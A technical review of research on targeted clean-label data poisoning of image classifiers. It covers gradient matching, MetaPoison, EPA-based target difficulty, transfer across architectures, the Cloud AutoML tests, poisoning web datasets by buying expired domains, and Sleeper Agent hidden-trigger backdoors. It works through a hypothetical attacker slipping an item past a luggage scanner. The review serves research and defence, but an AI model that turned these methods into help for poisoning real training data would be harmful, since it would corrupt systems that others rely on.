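A victim who gathers images from the web may also miss some of the poisons by chance. Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who posts 1,000 poisoned images on social media and a victim who scrapes 300 of them. They simulated this on ImageNet by removing a random part of the poisoned training set before training the victim's model. In a harder version, the surrogate had also trained on only a random part of the data.

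| Share of the victim's data removed | Surrogate trained on all the data | Surrogate trained on a random part |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so the difference between 80% and 100% is one run. The attack does not need every poison to reach the victim. But the test removed clean and poisoned images at the same rate, so the poisons' share of the training set barely changed. If a victim collected all the clean images but missed 700 of the 1,000 poisons, that share would fall to less than a third of what the attacker intended, and the attack would be harder.

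## What the success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet measure

A 90% poison success rate is an average over different targets and over victim networks trained with different random seeds. An attacker usually cares about one target, and the chance of success on that target may be near 100% or far below the average. The usefulness of a published rate therefore depends on how many targets the researchers tested, how they chose them and how much the targets differed.

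### Ten targets and eighty networks

Geiping and colleagues average their CIFAR-10 success rates over ten random cases, with eight victim networks per case. A case consists of a target image, an adversarial label and the training images to poison. Earlier work often used hand-picked pairs of classes, such as frogs and airplanes, which may be easier or harder to attack than most. Geiping and colleagues test every variant of the attack on the same ten cases, so that no variant benefits from easier cases, and they tuned the method on ten other cases.

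Ten is still a small number. The draw included three automobiles, two airplanes, two frogs, a dog, a cat and a truck, but no birds, deer, horses or ships.

The standard attack had an average success of 91.25% with a standard error of 6.14 points. Together these two figures reveal the result for each target. An average of 91.25% means that 73 of the 80 victims gave the adversarial label and seven did not. The printed standard errors in this set of experiments match the standard deviation of the ten targets' success rates divided by $\sqrt{10}$, and only one way of dividing seven failures among the targets gives 6.14, namely five for one target and two for another:

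$$\frac18\sqrt{\frac1{10}\left(\frac{5^2+2^2}{10}-0.7^2\right)}=0.0614.$$

Eight of the ten targets got the adversarial label from all eight victims, one got it from six, and one from only three. The 9% failure rate is therefore an average over targets with very different chances of escaping. Most had almost no chance, while one escaped in five of the eight victims.

Huang and colleagues had already noticed such differences with their own attack. In an appendix to *MetaPoison*, they used poisoned frogs against 20 airplane images, and success varied widely between images. They concluded that success depends more on the particular image than on the pair of classes. They also tried every pair of classes, using a tenth of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 10%, and the attack had some success with each pair. Trucks were the hardest class to get misclassified and frogs the easiest, but this ranking may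 not apply to other attacks, since airplanes were the hardest targets in later tests of gradient matching.

The random start of the poison optimisation seems to matter much less. For one bird image, Huang and colleagues made six sets of 500 poisons from different random seeds and trained 300 victims on each set. The six distributions of the adversarial loss were almost identical and centred near the point where the bird changes class, so about half the victims misclassified it. The victim's seed determines the outcome for a borderline target like this one, but it made no difference in eight attempts for the eight easiest targets of Geiping and colleagues.

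### What counts as a success, and as a budget

An attack counts as successful only if the network gives the target the adversarial label, so a target that ends up in a third class counts as a failure. Geiping and colleagues note that the target usually loses its correct label before it acquires the adversarial one. The published rates therefore understate how often the poisoned network misclassifies the target. Someone trying to get an explosive past a luggage scanner gains nothing if the network labels it a weapon, but the network is still wrong.

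The budget is less strict than it looks because each poison in these experiments replaces its clean original. The training set therefore stays the same size and loses a few clean images. Xu and colleagues point out that this is easier for the attacker than adding poisons to an intact clean set, which is closer to what happens when someone posts new images on the web.

For the main experiments in *MetaPoison*, Huang and colleagues optimised 5,000 poisons together and gave the victim a random subset, so a budget of 1% means 500 images drawn from those 5,000. In a test on one target, such a subset worked better than a set of only 500 poisons optimised together. They suggest that having more adjustable pixels makes the optimisation easier. The figures for small budgets therefore somewhat overstate how well the method works, at least for an attacker who has only 500 images to alter.

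The victim cannot detect the poisoning from the network's overall accuracy, at any budget. Geiping and colleagues measured a drop of about 0.1 percentage points, equivalent to about ten of the 10,000 test images, and a victim who has only the poisoned network has no clean accuracy figure for comparison.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-18 with a success rate of 80%, using a perturbation bound of 8 and a budget of 0.05%, or about 640 of nearly 1.3 million images. They again drew ten cases at random, most of which paired classes with little in common. For example, the attacker wanted the network to label an otter as a Labrador retriever, a burrito as a plunger and a king snake as a hyena.

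They also attacked VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2 networks, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16, and report that the results extend to these models. The attacker knew the architecture in each test.

Each ImageNet case had only one victim, so 80% means eight networks out of ten. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for that result is 49% to 94%. Ten successes out of ten would have an interval of 72% to 100%, which overlaps the first. The experiments therefore can't establish that one architecture is more vulnerable than another, or that a slightly larger budget helps, unless the difference is very large.

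The ImageNet results show that the attack works. With 1,000 classes, a clean network would give a target a randomly chosen wrong label less than once in a thousand cases, so even two successes out of ten would be hard to attribute to chance. The success rate is still uncertain, because the data fit both an attack that works about half the time and one that nearly always works.

The budget can also be measured as a share of the adversarial class, since all the poisons come from that class. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so a budget of 0.05% of the dataset covers about half of the class, and 0.1% covers nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% covers only a tenth of the class. An attacker who wants otters classified as Labradors on ImageNet would have to control about half of the Labrador photographs in the dataset at the 0.05% budget. This would be hard for a popular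 subject on the open web, but it may not be for a rare one.

The number of networks is small because testing the poisons takes a lot of compute. Making them took less than four GPU-hours, about a three-thousandth of the estimate for MetaPoison, but each test requires training an ImageNet network from scratch. Repeating the CIFAR-10 protocol would require training 80 of these networks for every bar in the chart.

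Small samples are still common in this field. *SAGE*, from October 2026, reports its results for gradient matching over 20 trials, each with a different target. With 20 trials, a success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%. The benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* uses 100 fixed cases on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of them against a ResNet-18, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 55%, and less often against other architectures.

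That 45% is half the rate Geiping and colleagues report for their own ten cases. The benchmark limits perturbations to 8, while their experiments allow 16, and it uses different targets. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* warns in general that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the test set-up, and that researchers had compared attacks with the same aims under inconsistent conditions.

### Several targets at once

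An attacker may want more than one image misclassified, so Geiping and colleagues also tested attacks with several targets on CIFAR-10. They used a bound of 16 and matched the poisons' gradient to the combined gradient of the targets. The last column gives the success rate multiplied by the number of targets.

| Targets | Budget | Success per target | Targets misclassified on average |
|---|---|---|---|
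| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 36% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 4% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6% | 46% | 1.85 |
| 6 | 6% | 31% | 1.85 |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 2.9 |

At a budget of 1%, going from one target to four cuts the success rate per target from 90% to 36%, partly because each target gets a smaller share of the poisons. But even with a budget of 4%, which gives each of the four targets as many poisons as the single target had, the rate is only 65%. With six targets and a budget of 6%, it is 31%.

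Geometry offers an explanation. Suppose the adversarial gradients of $T$ targets all have the same length and the cosine between any two of them is $r$. The cosine between their sum and any one of them is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\,r}{T}}.$$

If the targets have nothing in common, $r$ is zero and the formula gives $1/\sqrt T$. Poisons that perfectly matched the combined gradient of four such targets would have an alignment of only 0.5 with each target, and with sixteen targets the alignment would be 0.25. A larger budget strengthens the poisons' combined effect but does not align it more closely with any single target. This does not explain why success with four targets fell from 65% to 46% when the budget rose from 4% to 6%. That drop is a little over twice its standard error, so it may partly be chance.

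The formula also suggests that similar targets, such as different photographs of the same object, should be much easier to attack together. With ten targets and an $r$ of 0.5, the alignment with each is at most 0.74, compared with 0.32 for ten unrelated targets.

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, tests this with photographs of cars on a turntable, about 100 per car. When the attacker had one photograph, ordinary gradient matching mostly worked only on test photographs taken from about the same angle. When the attacker had ten photographs from different angles, a ResNet-18 gave the adversarial label to 82% of the remaining photographs, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. A small convolutional network did so for 30%. Adding the Euclidean distance to the loss raised these figures to 90% and 76%.

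The luggage attacker would therefore need photographs that cover most of the images the scanner might capture. The attack was less successful when the background and lighting also changed. In a test on five other objects, with 20 known photographs of each and victim networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, it succeeded 55% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also report success rates of 99.21% and 100% on the whole of ImageNet, each from a single trial. The 99.21% is a share of photographs, all classified by a network trained on one poisoned dataset, so its two decimal places don't indicate what would happen with another car or another seed.

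### Easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues have studied the differences between targets on a much larger scale. Their paper began as *Not All Samples Are Equal*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, which asked why some test images are more vulnerable than others. The version of September 2026 goes further and argues that average success rates hide how weak the attacks are against the hardest targets. (The paper uses ε for the budget, so "ε = 1%" there means 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and has nothing to do with pixel values.)

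In 900 gradient-matching attacks on airplane images, the average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks had a rate near that average. Every victim model misclassified the target in 58.67% of the attacks, and fewer than 40% of victims did so in another 17.44%. Excluding the attacks that succeeded on every victim, the average success rate was 49%.

To predict which targets are easy, Xu and colleagues watch how networks trained on clean data classify the image during training. They train $M$ networks for $N$ epochs and ask each one for its prediction after every epoch. The ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these predictions that are correct:

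$$\text{EPA}(x^t)=\frac1{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_{m,n}(x^t)=y^t\big],$$

where $\hat y_{m,n}$ is the prediction of network $m$ after epoch $n$, $y^t$ is the true label, and the bold 1 counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. On CIFAR-10 they use 100 networks and 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions per image. An image that every network learns early and never forgets has an EPA close to 1.

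Three automobile images illustrate the measure. For each image, Xu and colleagues tried all nine possible adversarial labels with eight victim networks per label, or 72 victim networks per image.

| Image | EPA | Correct clean predictions out of 4,000 | Successful attacks out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9988 | 3,995 | 16 |
| Medium EPA | 0.6775 | 2,710 | 65 |
| Low EPA | 0.0275 | 110 | 71 |

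The full experiment targeted the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes, again trying every adversarial label, which required training 72,000 victim networks. In one comparison of the two groups, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time against high-EPA targets and 93.83% against low-EPA targets. The gap was much smaller for cats and dogs, the classes that clean networks classify least accurately. Clean accuracy is 83% on cats and 86% on dogs, compared with over 90% on each of the other classes, so even the cat and dog images with the highest EPA were fairly easy to poison.

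A larger budget does not make up for a difficult target. Xu and colleagues varied the budget for ten targets at each extreme:

| Budget | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low EPA | 70% | 97.5% | 100% | – | – |
| High EPA | – | – | 64% | 77.5% | 72.5% |

Fifty poisons worked about as well against the easy targets as 2,500 did against the hard ones. Later attacks that start from more carefully chosen images also succeed with 50 to 100 poisons, so comparing poison counts between papers is of little use unless the targets are equally hard.

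One limit of EPA as a predictor is that it ignores the adversarial label, although an airplane may be easier to misclassify as a bird than as a frog. To account for the label, Xu and colleagues use the poisoning distance, which is the size of the single step down the adversarial gradient needed to give the target the adversarial label. They double the step until the label changes, find the threshold by binary search, and average the result over eight clean networks.

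Within each target class, they compared the easiest adversarial label to induce with the hardest. The easiest label had the smaller average poisoning distance in eight of the ten classes, all except cats and horses. But the differences in distance were mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, while individual targets varied by 0.03 to 0.05 around the average, so the prediction for a single image is rough. A third measure, a calculated lower bound on the budget the attack needs, also ranked the labels correctly in eight classes.

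The second, more serious limit is that EPA separates the 50 most stable images of a class from the 50 least stable well, but may be nearly useless for the hundreds in between. Among randomly chosen targets, its correlation with poison success was only −0.144. An ordinary linear correlation of that size would account for about 2% of the variation.

An earlier test on TinyImageNet, with four targets at each extreme, had seemed to support the predictor, but Xu and colleagues now report that it is much less reliable on that dataset. They suspect that with 200 classes, clean predictions fluctuate too much during training to be informative. They also used only eight clean networks instead of 100, which would add noise, although averaging over 40 epochs should remove some of it. The evidence that targets differ greatly in how easy they are to poison is therefore much stronger than the evidence for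 any method of predicting which ones are easy.

### Targets that clean networks already misclassify

Clean networks already misclassify some of the easy targets, such as the automobile with an EPA of 0.0275. Published success rates may therefore include attacks on images that would have been misclassified without poisoning. Geiping and colleagues draw targets at random and do not require clean networks to classify them correctly.

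The direct effect must be small, because a success requires one particular wrong label. A clean ResNet-18 misclassifies about 8% of CIFAR-10 test images. If its errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong labels, it would give a random target the adversarial label a little less than 1% of the time. Consistent with this estimate, Chen and colleagues' clean networks gave their car images the adversarial label in 0% to 1.1% of cases.

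Even for the worst automobile image, errors that the network would have made without poisoning explain few of the successes. A clean network gives the image only one label, so across nine adversarial labels and eight victim networks, at most about eight of the 72 attacks would have succeeded without any poison. With poison, 71 succeeded.

Misclassified targets could also raise the success rate indirectly, since an image that the network already misclassifies may be easier to push to any other label. The effect on CIFAR-10 can only be small, because even if the attack succeeded on every misclassified target, excluding those targets would lower the 91% average by less than one point. The effect could be larger on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-18 gets about 30% of validation images wrong. If three of the ten targets were misclassified and all three attacks succeeded, the rate for the other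 seven would be five out of seven, or 71%. Testing the ten targets on a clean network would show how many it misclassifies and would take little compute.

Before comparing adversarial labels, Xu and colleagues screen out prior errors by dropping any pair of target and label for which at least one of their clean networks gave the target that label at the end of training. This removes 1,135 of 9,000 pairs. They describe no such filter for the comparison of high and low EPA. Even if all 1,135 pairs belonged to the low-EPA half and every attack on them succeeded, removing them would only lower that half's average success rate from 94% to about 92%, so the gap between easy and hard targets would remain.

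In a stricter test, Xu and colleagues used only airplanes that the attacker wants labelled as birds. They compared two groups of these airplanes, and clean networks classify both groups correctly with near certainty by the end of training.

| Group | Final confidence in "airplane" | Average EPA | Poison success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 99.85% | 0.996 | 47% |
| Lower EPA | 99.99% | 0.925 | 91% |

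The networks' final predictions were slightly more confident for the second group, yet that group was almost twice as easy to poison. The two groups differ in how consistently the networks classified the images correctly during training. An EPA of 0.925 corresponds to a wrong answer in three epochs out of 40. This result is good evidence that vulnerability to poisoning is not just ordinary misclassification. It also means that a victim cannot find the vulnerable images by looking for low-confidence predictions.

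High-EPA targets were also harder to attack in fine-tuning, where the experiments included only targets that every clean network classified correctly. The bullseye attack succeeded against 50% of the high-EPA targets and 95% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded against 1% and 28%, respectively.

### Averages and worst cases

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an attack by its success on the hardest targets. This makes sense for comparing methods, because if every attack succeeds on most targets, their averages over random targets will differ little. At a budget of 1%, for example, gradient matching succeeded against 96% of victims for high-EPA dogs and 99% for low-EPA dogs. The gap was wider at smaller budgets, with rates of 74% and 96% at 0.5% and of 59% and 95% at 0.25%.

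Success on the hardest targets would understate the risk, because an attacker who can choose the target will choose an easy one. For this attacker, the most relevant figure in the study is that 58.67% of attacks on airplanes never failed. An attacker who has to target one given image can estimate the odds by training a few networks on the poisons before releasing them. Training eight such networks on CIFAR-10 takes 320 epochs in total, which is more computation than making the poisons takes but is still easily feasible. The average over random targets applies only to an attacker who neither chooses the target nor tests the poisons.

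The worst case for a defender is an image that is easy to poison. Xu and colleagues propose that defenders compute EPA for their most important images and watch those with low values, for instance by having a person check the network's prediction. Computing EPA on CIFAR-10 takes 100 clean training runs, but the same runs serve for every test image. Computing the poisoning distances for one image and one clean network then takes 1.3 seconds.

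The proposal suits a face-recognition system with a fixed list of people better than it suits the luggage scanner, because the scanner's operator has never seen the attacker's suitcase. It also assumes that the defender has clean data to train on. If the training set already contains the poisons, the measurements come from poisoned networks, and a successfully poisoned target could look stable.

EPA also requires the true label. Xu and colleagues offer a substitute that measures how often the networks give their most common prediction, whether or not it is correct. This prediction was wrong for only nine of the 2,000 test images with the most consistent predictions, but for almost 20% of the whole test set.

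An average or worst-case success rate doesn't show how many targets the attack is nearly certain to succeed on and how many it is nearly certain to fail on. Researchers who train eight victims per target already have the individual rates, so they could report all ten instead of a mean and standard error.

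## Unknown architectures and commercial training services

Most of the success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from gray-box tests, which are still the usual set-up. In *SAGE*, from October 2026, the gradient-matching attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, and Xu and colleagues also give the attacker the clean training set. A company that runs luggage scanners has no reason to publish any of this. The attacker would have to make the poisons on an available network and hope they also work on the company's.

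### Training settings and training data

Wrong guesses about the victim's training settings reduce the attack's success fairly little, at least with the poisons in *MetaPoison*. Huang and colleagues made these for a six-layer network trained with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no augmentation or weight decay. The attack succeeded 95% of the time when victims used the same settings, 83% to 98% with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2, and 83% to 96% with batches of 16 to 256 images. The success rate was 94% with weight decay and 76% with random crops and flips. Among the batch sizes, the smallest had the lowest success rate. The noisier gradients from small batches should make the attack harder, but the rates do not rise steadily with batch size.

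The attacker does not need the victim's exact training set either. In the small ImageNet test, the attack worked even though the surrogate and the victim trained on different random parts of the data.

### Poisons made on a different architecture

The gradients of two networks with different architectures have different numbers of entries, so an attacker cannot match one against the other. For poisons to transfer, the perturbations that align the poisons' gradient with the target's in the surrogate must also align them in the victim. This is plausible if the two networks respond to similar features, since the similarity of two images' gradients depends on the activations they share. However, minimizing the alignment loss on a single surrogate does not ensure alignment in the victim.

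Geiping and colleagues measured transfer using the CIFAR-10 benchmark from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, with a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 8. Each column below shows results for a different victim model.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

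None of the four older attacks in the benchmark succeeded more than 4% of the time against any of the three networks.

With a single ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the attack lost 9 percentage points on MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones. That drop could be chance, since it is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference if the results are independent. The loss on VGG11 was 37 points, far too much to be chance. ResNets and MobileNet-V2 have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layers that follow, but VGG networks do not. This may be why poisons made on a ResNet work better on MobileNet-V2 than on VGG11, though the benchmark does not test this explanation.

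Xu and colleagues cite the benchmark for their claim that attacks through surrogate models "suffer a severe performance drop". Gradient matching suffers such a drop with VGG11 but not with MobileNet-V2. If the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, the attack might therefore lose very little of its effectiveness or almost all of it.

The loss was smaller when He and colleagues allowed larger perturbations. They made poisons on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, and tested them on CIFAR-10 with and without the sharpness step.

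| Victim | Gradient matching | With the sharpness step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.5% | 75.2% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Pretrained vision transformer | 36.2% | 41.5% |

Here the attack was 59% as successful on VGG11 as on ResNet-18, compared with 18% in the benchmark. The looser bound is the most obvious reason, although the two experiments also used different targets and training schedules. If the bound is the reason, not knowing the architecture hurts attackers more when they have to keep their perturbations small.

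The sharpness step added 5 to 7 points for every victim, so it strengthened the attack overall but did little to reduce the loss from a change of architecture. This is unsurprising because the step searches for an unfavourable set of weights only within the surrogate's architecture, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge.

VGG networks are not generally resistant to poisons made on other architectures. In *MetaPoison*, poisons made on a ResNet-20 worked better on VGG13 than on new ResNet-20s:

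| Poisons made on | Six-layer network | ResNet-20 | VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet-20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

These figures are for a budget of 1% and victims trained without data augmentation. The attack used many surrogates and a colour shift as well as a bound of 8, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for gradient matching.

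The results show that a surrogate with the victim's architecture is not always the best choice. Poisons made on either of the other two networks worked better against a VGG13 than poisons made on another VGG13. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because their VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread over the batch and may keep poisons from overfitting to the surrogate. If so, an attacker who chose a good surrogate could do reasonably well without knowing the victim's architecture, but three architectures are too few to settle this.

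Geiping and colleagues also tested transfer between common architectures on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16. They found that poisons made on one architecture could cause the planned error in another. Each result averages only ten runs, which is enough to show that transfer happens but too few to rank the pairs of architectures reliably.

### Mixed ensembles

An attacker who is unsure of the architecture can make the poisons on several at once. If surrogate $k$ has weights $\theta_k$ and $\mathcal B_k$ is its alignment loss, one way to do this is to minimise the average

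$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal B_k(\Delta,\theta_k).$$

Each term compares two gradients within one network, so the networks can have different numbers of weights. The networks share only the perturbations $\Delta$, which must produce a reasonable match in all of them.

The last row of the benchmark table shows the result for two ResNet-18s, two MobileNet-V2s and two VGG11s. Success on VGG11 rose from 8% with a single ResNet-18 to 35%, a gain of about five standard errors. The changes on the other two networks were within the range expected from chance. One poisoned dataset could therefore work against three architectures without a clear loss on any of them.

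However, each of the three victims had the same architecture as two of the surrogates. The experiment shows that an attacker can prepare for a short list of architectures, but it does not show how well the poisons would work on an architecture outside that list. Leaving VGG11 out of the ensemble and then attacking it would have tested this. The table also lacks a result for poisons made only on VGG11s, so it is unclear how much covering the other two architectures reduces the attack's success on VGG11.

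On ImageNet, an ensemble of several architectures would take less compute to assemble than an ensemble of a single architecture, because pretrained networks for many architectures are already public.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. These designs differ more than a ResNet and a VGG network do, so the 36% success rate that He and colleagues report on a vision transformer for poisons made on a ResNet-18 is quite high. But their transformer was pretrained, so both the architecture and the starting weights changed, and the result does not show how well the poisons would transfer to a transformer trained from scratch.

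In a bachelor's thesis, Peery attacked DeiT-Ti, a small transformer that was also fine-tuned from public pretrained weights. The attacker's task was easier here because the surrogate had the same architecture and starting weights as the victim.

The attack failed when the victim followed the recommended CIFAR-100 fine-tuning recipe, which includes Mix-Up and CutMix. The budget was only 0.1%, or 50 images, but the perturbation bound was a loose 32. In a related test, Peery inserted the poisons halfway through training, at the same weights the attacker had used to craft them, and the network gave the target the adversarial label. On CIFAR-10, with lighter augmentation, a budget of 1% and the same bound, the attack made all eight victims classify a dog as a frog.

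Peery took the failure as a sign that vision transformers are naturally robust to poisoning. The evidence for this is weak, because each result concerns a single target, and the failed attack had a tenth as many poisons as the successful one and faced much heavier augmentation. Either difference could explain the failure.

Further tests in the thesis covered four targets and perturbed only 12 of the 16 patches of each poison. With randomly chosen poison images, the attack succeeded in 12 of 15 runs at a perturbation bound of 32 and in six of 12 runs at a bound of 16. The bound thus seems to matter for transformers much as it does for convolutional networks.

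*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) provides better evidence about transformers trained from random weights. It used a variant of gradient matching to mark ImageNet so that the dataset's owner could later tell whether someone had trained a model on it. The targets are images of random noise, each with a randomly chosen label. The owner runs a suspect model on these images and counts how often the chosen label is among its top ten predictions. The method detected transformers and ResNets trained with modern recipes, including heavy augmentation. It still worked when the owner's model and the suspect model had different architectures, though with less confidence.

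This shows that matched gradients can influence a transformer trained from scratch, but the detection test is much easier to pass than a targeted attack. A model that never saw the marked data has a 1% chance of putting a given label in its top ten, so three hits on ten noise images would occur by chance in only about one model in 9,000. The same result would be much weaker as an attack, because the poisoner would have succeeded on only three targets in ten, possibly without the chosen label ranking first for any of them. Noise images may also be easier targets than photographs, because the training set contains no clean images of the same kind to teach the model a correct label for them.

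### Getting images into a dataset

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker's images reach the victim. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could arrange this. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions or labels, so each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and change the images that later users receive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, datasets of hundreds of millions of images, for no more than $60 a year.

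The researchers bought a few expired domains for each dataset they studied, served no images from them and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also described an attack through Wikipedia, whose regular snapshots are used in many text datasets. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot records the page stays in the snapshot.

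An attacker who buys a domain can replace an image but not its caption. In practice, this is much less restrictive than the clean-label condition, although the attacker cannot choose the label in either case. If nobody compares the new images with their captions, the attacker can pick an address whose caption names the adversarial class and put the target itself there, which makes gradient matching unnecessary. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on a local copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The resulting model, trained on images and captions together, misclassified the chosen image as planned 60% of the time.

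Gradient matching is useful to an attacker when someone inspects the images, as in the luggage example, or when people label them after collection. The attacker then needs images from one class. Among the datasets in the study, collections of celebrity faces are closest to the classification tasks on which researchers test gradient matching. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, about 600 of its 100,000 images. That is six times the 0.1% budget of many ImageNet experiments. However, the poisons for one attack must all show the same person, and the cheapest domains may host pictures of many people.

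Images on the web also change for benign reasons. Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million images in LAION-400M differed noticeably from the originals within months of the dataset's release. If a website resizes or compresses a poisoned image, it may remove part of the perturbation. An attacker can prevent this only by hosting the image on a domain they own.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had carried out the domain attack and found none. In CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images, only one of the larger domains had both changed hands and replaced its images, and it was serving an advertisement. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the original study adopted checks that reveal whether a downloaded image has changed. These checks would not catch poisoned images that were already online when the maintainers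 first collected the data.

### The tests on Google's AutoML

Google's Cloud AutoML trained image classifiers for customers who uploaded labelled images. Customers set a limit on training time and chose how fast the finished model should be, but could not see its architecture or how Google trained it. In two of the papers, researchers attacked models from this service by uploading poisoned datasets themselves.

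| | *MetaPoison* | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, up to 950 images per class |
| Architecture of the surrogates | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Budget | 0.5% and other values | 0.1% |
| Perturbation bound | 8, plus a colour shift | 32 |
| Targets | ten birds | one otter |
| Adversarial label | dog | Labrador retriever |
| Models trained by the service | 20 | 5 |
| Adversarial label in first place | over 15% at a 0.5% budget | 1 of 5 |
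| Adversarial label in the top five | not applicable | 5 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues trained two models for each bird, 20 in total. A success rate just over 15% means about three or four successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Validation accuracy hardly changed. The same kind of poisons had succeeded against 72% of new ResNet-20s at a budget of 1%. The budgets differ, but the gap in success rates is large enough to suggest that the attack was much less effective on the unknown system.

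Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on Cloud AutoML using the first of their ten ImageNet cases. The service accepted at most a million images, so they uploaded about three quarters of the dataset and had it train five models. All five reached 69% accuracy on the validation images. Every model ranked Labrador among its top five predictions for the otter, but only one ranked it first, so the poison success was 20%.

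The test used a single target, so it provides little evidence of how often the attack would work in general. The five models differ only in the random choices of training, so even five successes would have shown only that this otter was vulnerable. One success in five gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 62%, which applies to repeated training on the same poisons, not to attacks on other images. Geiping and colleagues had also already attacked this otter successfully, making a ResNet-18 classify it as a Labrador with the same budget and a bound of only 8.

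The attack on AutoML allowed pixel changes of up to 32, four times the bound in the main ImageNet result, and its budget was twice as large. Geiping and colleagues state that the black-box attack required larger perturbations. The test therefore provides no evidence that poisons as faint as those in the main experiment would have worked on the service. A change of 32 is an eighth of a pixel's full range, so a careful inspector would be more likely to notice it.

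With a budget of 0.1%, nearly every Labrador photograph that AutoML trained on was a poison. Poisons also made up almost the entire adversarial class in the other ImageNet tests with this budget. The *MetaPoison* test had a larger budget, 0.5%, but that was only 250 of the 5,000 dog images in CIFAR-10.

The top-five result is harder to interpret. A random label would be in the top five of 1,000 only 0.5% of the time, but a model might rank "Labrador" highly for a picture of another furry animal even without poisoning. Geiping and colleagues describe the attack as moving the label into the top five, but they do not report its rank in models that AutoML trained on clean images. The one case in which the label ranked first is better evidence that the poisons had an effect, though a clean comparison would make it more convincing too.

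Google did not disclose the training procedure, so AutoML may have fine-tuned networks already trained on other images instead of training them from scratch in either experiment. Together, the two tests make it likely that clean-label poisons can influence a commercial model whose design the attacker does not know. However, they do not give a reliable success rate, and the evidence for gradient matching comes from one image and unusually strong perturbations.

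Nobody can repeat the experiments on the original service. Google Cloud deprecated that version of AutoML Vision in January 2023, shut it down on 31 July 2024 and directed customers to its newer platform, Vertex AI. Google has also closed the AutoML products for text and video, and now directs those customers to fine-tune Gemini, its family of large pretrained models. No later test of gradient matching on a commercial training or fine-tuning service seems to have been published, although a little-noticed one may exist.

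## Better starting images, hidden triggers and other uses of gradient matching

The perturbation bound keeps every poison close to its starting image, so a poor starting image limits how effective the poison can be. Geiping and colleagues picked their starting images at random from the adversarial class. Later attacks choose these images more carefully or generate new ones, and some match the gradient of something other than a single photograph.

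The starting image affects how long a poison's gradient is and how well it can align with the adversarial gradient. An image the surrogate classifies confidently has a short gradient, and a small perturbation may not lengthen it much.

Good starting images matter more when the attacker has few poisons. Suppose $P$ poisons have gradients of equal length, each with cosine $c$ to the adversarial gradient, and that the parts pointing elsewhere are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between their sum and the adversarial gradient is then

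$$\frac{c\sqrt P}{\sqrt{1+(P-1)\,c^2}}.$$

With a $c$ of 0.1, 500 poisons reach a combined alignment of 0.91, but 50 poisons reach only 0.58. To reach 0.91 with 50 poisons, the attacker would need a $c$ of 0.30 for each one.

### Sleeper Agent: a trigger that is absent from the training data

A backdoor attacker wants the network to misclassify any image from a chosen source class that carries a trigger. Most backdoor attacks put the trigger in the training images, where an inspector may see it. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses gradient matching to keep the trigger out of the training images. The trigger is a small colourful patch, 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 30 × 30 on ImageNet, and the poisons are correctly labelled images with ordinary bounded perturbations.

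With a trigger, the luggage attacker could put the same sticker on any suitcase and would no longer need to predict exactly what the scanner will capture. However, the experiments add the patch to the image file, so they do not show that a printed sticker would work.

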